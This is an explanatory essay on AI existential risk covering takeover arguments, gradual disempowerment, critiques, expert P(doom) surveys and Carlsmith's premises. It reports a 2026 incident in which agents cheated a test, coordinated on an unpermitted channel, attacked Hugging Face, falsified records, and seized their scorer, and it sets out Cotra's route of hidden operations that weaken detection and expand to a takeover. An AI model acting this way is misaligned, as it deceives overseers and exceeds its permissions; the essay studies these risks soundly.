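
The same arithmetic shows how the argument could fail. An AI that cares only about its current task usually has little to lose from retraining next month, and one that gives great weight to staying correctable would count successful resistance as a failure. The argument depends on training that produces long-term goals, and current evidence of cheating on tests doesn't establish that. However, companies want AI that can carry out projects lasting months, and training on such projects would presumably encourage longer-term goals.

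### Yudkowsky and Soares's version, and Christiano's

Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The institute wants the world to delay superintelligence for as long as necessary.

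AI didn't stop at the human level in chess or Go, and advocates of a slowdown expect it to pass people at more and more tasks until it is better at everything. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't specify an AI's values because they grow it without understanding it. It also argues that developers can't just train an AI to be nice, because training for general competence gives it goals of its own.

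MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it could try to bring about are incompatible with human life. People need air, water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that rebuilt the planet for some other purpose would preserve these only if it had a reason to.

This last step is weaker than it looks. Most possible arrangements of bricks aren't houses, but builders produce houses quite reliably because they don't arrange bricks at random. Training doesn't produce goals at random either, and it starts from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving children, and it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. These desires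 are related to what evolution selected for, but clever people found ways to satisfy them without getting the calories or having the children.

The evolution analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from its target. But developers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they produce and change their methods. How much this helps depends on how well they can inspect their systems, and the book's critics and defenders disagree about that. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier complains that some examples don't quite make sense and that the book never fully explains some of its premises. It is fair to raise that complaint about the step from "we can't guarantee good goals" to "everyone will die."

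Christiano makes fewer assumptions about what AI will want. He starts from behaviour people have already seen in AI systems, pursuing high scores dishonestly, and asks what it would lead to in far more capable systems. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

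El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes how an OpenAI board member thinks an AI accident might begin. AI systems that cheat to get high scores could come to treat people as the main obstacle, because people might interfere. Such systems would do better if people were distracted, or if everything people relied on to check them had been hacked. They might take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until nobody could dislodge them.

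Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe, while Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also partly disagrees with them about what a disaster would involve. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he can imagine humanity surviving under AI rule. He would still consider that terrible because people would no longer govern themselves.

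Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Christiano over remedies for the same reason. If present methods are almost bound to fail, more time helps only if somebody uses it to find very different ones. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, so that they have the security and oversight to slow down much more when it matters most. His worry is also easier to test. If penalties reliably made models honest, even on tests they had never seen, he would have much less reason to worry. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a weak AI's honesty is poor evidence about a superintelligence.

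### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on a test, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems that each required exploiting a known flaw in a program and retrieving a hidden piece of data as proof. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems were impossible. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week on a channel they had no permission to use.

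Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers as early accounts assumed. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, explains this in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The investigators found that the agents already had a general way to get the answers without solving the problems. But the agents inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they set up joint projects to fool it.

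Two of the findings surprised Cotra because they went beyond ordinary cheating. Agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, sometimes after pressure from other agents. They also tried to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained an entry that misrepresented what the agent had done, although these entries looked like small tests and were fairly easy to spot.

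The agents also got into a computer cluster inside OpenAI. Christiano says they ended up controlling the system evaluating them and gave themselves high scores. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised.

The investigation has important gaps. OpenAI restricted it to one week of activity and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyze it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

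The incident closely matches the early steps of the misalignment argument. The agents pursued the measured result instead of the intended one, and they worked on deception because they might be checked. Nobody told them to cooperate, attack another company or falsify records. Some people replied that the agents were only following OpenAI's instruction to complete the test. Astral Codex Ten answers that misalignment was always going to look like an AI carrying out an instruction in a way its makers never wanted.

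The same essay lists some mitigating factors. A test of hacking naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the agents could do the work, and the test environment may have been badly built. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description, since secrecy and deception may be useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete a task, even if it has no wider ambition. That seems right about these agents, but it's hardly reassuring, because the misalignment argument predicts this kind of deception and doesn't require an AI to start out with wider ambitions.

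Descriptions of the incident can also exaggerate it. Dwarkesh Patel wrote of three successive "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, supports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint about this language. Seth accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better tests and containment. Words like "civilisation" and "sacrifice" suggest feelings and loyalties that nobody has shown the agents to have, and what the agents did is just as alarming without those words.

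The incident was not an attempted takeover, though Christiano says it followed almost the same course as one would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Those differences are large, but it is still unknown whether similar agents would have gone further under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to answer that question and to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Without knowing the cause, nobody can be confident that a fix has removed it.

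### From one company to a takeover

Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier. In the takeover she envisions, agents first set up a hidden operation that keeps running without permission on an AI company's own computers, and they weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company builds more capable models, the agents try to make those models serve the group too. The company meanwhile hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls both the company and the development of future models. If governments and armed forces depend on those models by then, the group could seize power by force.

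Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of August 2026. She doesn't predict a takeover by then, although some readers thought she did. One of them considered the ways AI might overpower people, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear threats, and thought most would be unavailable so soon. The route she describes avoids part of this objection, because people themselves would supply the computers, build the better models and connect them to the armed forces.

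Christiano adds that AI could have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. These systems wouldn't have to beat people in every area, since they could concentrate on whichever one people defended worst.

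People would presumably try to stop an AI incident from getting worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks much of the disagreement is about whether they could. Christiano believes that a similar incident with much stronger models could be hard to recover from, partly because a company might not be able to afford to undo the damage. Shutting down every affected system is expensive if the whole business runs on them, and managers may hesitate when the evidence is unclear. Mowshowitz suspects that many people don't believe an incident could snowball in this way.

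He also lists ways it could end better. An AI that had secured its high score might lose interest in further control, or judge that a takeover was too risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it. Each of these is plausible, and people did notice the July incident in time, although it took them two months. The takeover argument requires that, in at least one incident at some company, none of these things happens. That condition is hard to meet in any single incident, but it becomes easier to meet if incidents keep happening and the models keep improving.

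### Handing over control gradually

People could also lose control without any deception or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how soldiers and police restrain governments, and argues more broadly that companies and states mostly serve people because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people have less power to make them.

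A bank might let AI decide small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Ten years later, AI decides all the loans, the staff who knew how to decide them have left, and the regulator uses another AI to check the decisions because no person can follow them. Everyone made a sensible choice at each step. But if the public then wanted different lending rules, it would depend on AI to work out what was possible, apply the rules and report whether they had worked.

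Competition pushes people to delegate more to AI. Christiano points out that refusing to use AI carries its own risks when other people, companies and countries are using it. A bank that kept human loan officers might lose its customers to one that used AI instead. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon says that devotion to advanced AI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations become more devoted to it whatever their original aim. If that's even partly true, the organisations that delegate most will grow fastest, and a general wish to keep people in charge won't change the outcome much.

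AI could also make decisions less diverse. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, around ten minds would decide almost everything. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake at once, whereas human loan officers make different mistakes and some of them object to bad rules.

People already depend on AI to some extent. The investigators of the July incident used it because reading the records by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they will have to rely on some AI systems to review others. If the reviewing models are also misaligned, the gradual route and the takeover route will be hard to tell apart.

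Late in 2026 this became a public dispute about what the companies intend. Critics use the word "handoverism" for the idea that AI should eventually take charge of society. The policy writer Dean Ball called it the silent consensus of people who work on AI, but the alignment researcher Jan Leike denied that it was. Axios reported that its sources describe a widespread belief at Anthropic that people should let superintelligent AI take over some decisions, and that executives at rival companies increasingly object to this idea.

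Dario Amodei rejected this angrily in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in full. Amodei compares rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he writes, people should never trade self-determination for efficiency. He thinks AI should often do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he distinguishes these from governing the world. He also accepts limits on AI in some jobs. Anthropic said in early November that it doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

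Mowshowitz finds Amodei's position consistent with his earlier statements but doubts that any company has a way to achieve it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed one, in which people would use AI to monitor AI and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. But Barak thinks the world will lose control on its current path, and his plan would need a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is at least as bad or would soon collapse.

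That conclusion is too strong, since the failure to find a good plan in a few years is weak evidence that none exists. But Amodei's distinction between jobs and government is also harder to maintain than he suggests. Designing a cancer drug is a job and deciding which cancers deserve research money is a political choice, but an AI that writes the forecasts, ranks the options and drafts the budget could settle most of that choice before any minister signs. It is more useful to ask whether people could still take the work back. A ministry that keeps enough trained staff to reject the AI's budget and write another has delegated a job, but if it dismisses them it gives up some control, even if a minister still signs the budget.

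### Progress in alignment

Many researchers think today's models are fairly well aligned. Despite its title, the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls most current language models pretty well aligned. Its author would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, slightly more than those of a typical person. Developers also rate the present danger as low, and METR agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of catastrophic risk from its July models.

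AI could also help with alignment research. In August 2026, AI systems that did alignment work themselves mitigated ten target failures. If this continues, the progress that makes AI more dangerous would also provide more and faster automated researchers to make it safe, and slowing AI down would slow their work too.

These are good reasons to doubt that failure is certain, but they mostly concern problems that people can already see. People have to identify a failure before they can mitigate it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that alignment would be much less worrying if it only meant training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. The remaining fear is about models whose bad behaviour people can't detect, either because the models hide it or because nobody understands their work.

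Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects misalignment to become a different kind of problem as models pass human ability. In a podcast with Tom Reed (2026), he says the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence and that these could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Christiano's organisation is searching for a different method, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

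Alignment research done by AI is much harder to check than mathematics. People can use a proof from an AI they don't trust because checking a proof is easier than finding one. But the obvious way to test a claim that a training method makes superintelligence safe is to build the superintelligence. Amodei accepts that companies must be careful with automated alignment research because they may not be able to trust an AI's work on it. Low present risk gives people time to do this research, but it is weak evidence about the risk from systems much more capable than their supervisors.

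### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind the takeover argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. New methods have to be turned into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories took around 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, which gives people time to find faults.

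Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give an AI important powers until it had proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People can also control a system without perfectly aligning it, by auditing it, monitoring it, limiting what it can reach and building in fail-safes, as they do with other machines they don't fully trust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

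They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which AI can rise far above people, because different abilities don't fit neatly on one. In their view, safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world. People have much the same brains as their ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools, and AI can be one of those tools.

Both sides can cite the July incident as support. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could say that OpenAI failed at ordinary security, and that better containment and monitoring would have stopped the agents much earlier. Readers of Cotra's essay asked why such a test was connected to the internet at all. The incident did not require superintelligence, and it did little harm.

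But slow adoption offers little protection inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before the public could use them. AI companies also adopt their own products very quickly, and Anthropic says that agents write the large majority of the code for its new models. Cotra's route begins inside an AI company. It eventually requires governments and armed forces to depend on AI, so slow adoption there would still help, unless fear of falling behind made them hurry.

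Gradual trials also work best on AI that doesn't hide its faults. The robot that steals paper clips fails its trial because it steals openly. An AI that recognised the trial and behaved well until it had more power would pass. Nobody has shown that current models could keep this up for years, but the July agents did change their behaviour because they expected to be checked.

The objection about intelligence is correct, but it leaves most of the takeover argument intact. MIRI itself expects weak AIs to have a mix of abilities, some below the human level and some far above it, although it thinks strong AIs will be well outside the human range. An AI that wrote bad novels could still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking, planning and AI research. But the objection does undermine the assumption that an AI that excels at research will automatically be just as good at politics or war.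 Those skills may depend on experience that takes time to get, and on the cooperation of people who can refuse.

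## What surveys and named experts say about the probability

People who know the same arguments about misuse and loss of control give very different probabilities of disaster. A person's estimate is informally called their P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so every P(doom) is a judgement. Surveys can show how worried experts are and whether they are becoming more worried, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the experts are right.

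### AI researchers

The best-known figure, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from a survey in October 2023. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invited people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. The researchers often gave respondents different wordings of a question at random to see how much the wording mattered (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

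In the broadest version of the question, researchers estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, someone who expected people to live on under AI rule could have answered 90%. News outlets nevertheless ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

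Other respondents got narrower wordings. One added a limit of 100 years, and the mean fell to 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Another covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, twice the median for the broad wording, even though the broad wording includes those catastrophes too, probably because naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace fairly replies to critics that four variants of the question produced similar medians, one at 10% and the rest at 5%.

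In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors*, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The published paper gives a range of 38% to 51% because it includes a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst option in that question was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave that option a median probability of 5%, so the worry predates ChatGPT.

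AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the broad wording, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three wordings, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

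The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. Many people give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their minds. If 49% of researchers, rather than 51%, had answered at least 10%, the median would have been below 10% and might still have been 5%. Researchers probably became more worried, but not twice as worried. They answered long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their views may have changed since.

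### Who didn't answer

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest survey and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 15% in 2023. A reader of Grace's summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the comparison could only use what the researchers already knew about people who didn't respond, which didn't include their opinions on extinction.

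Most researchers invited to the latest survey did not respond. If all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would be about 5%, not 51%. That is very unlikely, but nobody can rule out a smaller bias in the same direction. There could also be a bias the other way. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

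Answers about timing vary with the wording of the question, which is another reason for caution. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but those asked about every occupation gave the same chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. Even for the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who named a year for a given probability and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities for set years. If wording can move a date by decades, a few percentage points of extinction risk shouldn't carry much weight.

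Researchers who think extinction is possible may still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer.

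The researchers also disagreed about whether AI should slow down. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so quite a few evidently acknowledge the danger but don't want a slowdown. They may think delay wouldn't help, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

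### Safety specialists, forecasters and other groups

In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit on existential risk asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. No answer was below 5%, and the highest was 95%.

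The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also include other causes. One respondent expected extinction to come mainly through nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad.

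A critic who knew the event complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views, then recommended essays by central figures in the same circle before asking everyone's opinion. An organiser agreed that the guests were a selected group but doubted that the essays had much influence, because many guests would have thought about these questions before the survey. The selection matters more than the essays. People who think AI is harmless rarely build careers in AI safety, so a high median among safety leaders is to be expected whether or not the danger is real.

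Even among AI safety researchers, estimates differ widely by employer. An older informal survey asked 44 people who researched long-term AI issues how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 80% among respondents from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, and about 21% among those from OpenAI.

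A Harvard audience was more worried than the summit's guests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to hear about the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. The organisers had adapted the broad AI Impacts question and added a note about "unimpeded" development. They attribute the gap between this audience and AI researchers largely to who chose to come, the altered wording and the progress of AI since 2023.

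In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that put the same questions to subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that figure came from the experts, and superforecasters gave far lower ones. Individual answers mostly ranged from below one in a million to 37%.

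Superforecasters have better forecasting records, while AI experts know more about AI. But superforecasters earned those records on events that happened within months or a few years, such as elections. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so the tournament can't show which group to trust.

The institute has since set up a panel that makes repeated forecasts, so it can check at least some of them. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance or better of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came a year later. That counts against the more cautious quarter, though one result can't show that 30% was unreasonable, and it is weak evidence about whether their views on extinction are right. In spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's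 people. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article on that work, the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second-best is that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

Some surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The botnet that Amodei fears would easily meet that definition, although the world would recover from it.

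Researchers have also asked language models the AI Impacts question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% estimate agrees with the latest human median, but it is hardly independent evidence because language models learn from what people write.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as catastrophe, by when and on what condition | Median | Mean |
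|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | AI researchers (352 in the whole survey) | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction; no deadline; assumes machines that outperform people at every task | 5% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | Extinction from AI this century; no condition | Near 3% for experts, far lower for superforecasters | – |
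| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI; no deadline or condition | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same question as in 2023 | 10% | 18.3% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030; business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of 24 separate risks | – |
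| Pre-summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100; no condition | 25% | 34% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | A self-selected Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI; "unimpeded" development | In the 40–60% band | 50.5% |

### Named experts

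Widely circulated lists of famous people's P(doom) usually leave out what each person was estimating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces one that runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Christiano at 46% without specifying which event he was estimating or under what conditions.

In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano said his roughly even odds are for an AI takeover, and apply only if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He doesn't expect development to go that fast, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still calls it exceptionally high with realistic policies. He also said that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events behind the number, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%.

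Geoffrey Irving also gives roughly even odds, but of a worse outcome. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Christiano, by contrast, can imagine people surviving a takeover. Irving's estimate also isn't limited to the fastest possible development. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and says it reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it's too late to change course.

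Several people inside the AI companies put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he sees a greater than 10% chance of it happening within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at no less than 10%, which he calls absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, a Czech article on interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative, because it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

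In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said on BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of human extinction from AI over the next ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. He had earlier given an estimate of 10% to 20%, and elsewhere he has called such numbers wild guesses and gut feelings.

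Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He has also spoken of a 25% chance that things go very badly. Neither "catastrophic" nor "very badly" necessarily means extinction, and a permanent dictatorship would presumably count as things going very badly.

LeCun's words are also vaguer than the 0.01% maximum on the list. Axios quotes him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He clearly thinks the danger is tiny, but someone who puts a nuclear holocaust at 1% could agree with his comparison and still put AI doom at 0.1%, ten times the listed maximum.

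Personal interests could distort these estimates in either direction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, claims that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of what she says about the risk, because a laboratory pays her.

### Reading the numbers together

The mean is often well above the median because a few people give very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, close to the figures in the 2023 survey, and the two highest answers account for nearly three quarters of the mean. The median better describes a typical researcher's view. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, but it gives a lot of influence to people who may have answered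 80% without much thought.

The conditions an estimate assumes matter at least as much. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% in an all-out race and 10% with careful development, and think both paths equally likely. Their overall estimate would then be 30%, and they could honestly quote any of the three numbers. A low estimate therefore isn't necessarily an argument against regulation. As one reader of Hanania's article pointed out, some optimists may expect governments to act in time.

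Some of these estimates can be compared fairly despite their different definitions. A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it, so two people disagree if one gives the narrower event a higher probability than the other gives the wider one. Irving gives 50% to everyone dying, while the median AI researcher gives 10% to extinction or disempowerment, so different definitions can't explain that gap. But Hinton's 10% for extinction within a decade is compatible with the safety leaders' 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100.

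It's also fair to compare answers to the same question from similar groups, such as AI researchers in 2023 and 2024, or experts and superforecasters in the same tournament. But the Harvard audience's median of about 50%, compared with 5% for AI researchers, doesn't show that the audience was ten times as worried, because it answered a different question and only people interested in the subject came.

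Experts disagree partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That is a reason to give their low estimates somewhat less weight, but it doesn't show that reading more would change their minds, since the people who read most about AI safety are often those who already found it convincing.

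The exact probability may not matter much for some decisions. Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, which is trying to make it far smaller. That seems right when so many lives are at stake. But if the chance is less than one in 10,000, as LeCun believes, a long delay could easily do more harm than it prevents.

People also use survey figures to answer questions the surveys didn't ask. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing and pausing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They justify this with the 5% median for extinction, the share of researchers who gave at least 10%, and an older figure of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. None of those surveys asked about a race between states, and none of the figures is 15%. The 15% is reasonable to try in a model, but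 the survey citations make it look more like a measurement than it is.

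## Estimates built from premises, and what they can support

Most people who answered the surveys gave a number without showing how they reached it. A few writers have divided the path to catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities. Readers can then see which step they disagree with and put in their own number. But small changes to the steps can change the result a lot, and some critics think governments shouldn't use such estimates at all.

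### Carlsmith's six premises

Suppose a traveller has a 50% chance of missing a train and, if that happens, a 40% chance of missing a flight. The chance of missing the flight because of the train is 50% of 40%, or 20%. The 40% applies only to days when the traveller has missed the train. Someone who instead used the chance of missing a flight on an ordinary day, perhaps 2%, would get 1% and badly underestimate the risk.

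Carlsmith (2021) uses this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the risk that misaligned AI will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers AI that outperforms the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or political strategy, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could gain from power over people.

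| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
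| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

His reasons are more useful than the exact figures. He gives a 20% chance that the incentives turn out to be weak, perhaps because collections of specialised programs can do most of the work. He expects it to be very hard to build AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but perhaps not so hard to build AI that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and developers would worry about lawsuits and regulators. He adds that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of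 Hurricane Katrina, is very far from humans losing control.

Carlsmith expects smaller accidents before a trillion-dollar one, and his 65% estimate for damage on that scale allows for the chance that people learn from the smaller ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of this kind. The estimate should fall if companies respond well to it and rise if similar incidents keep happening.

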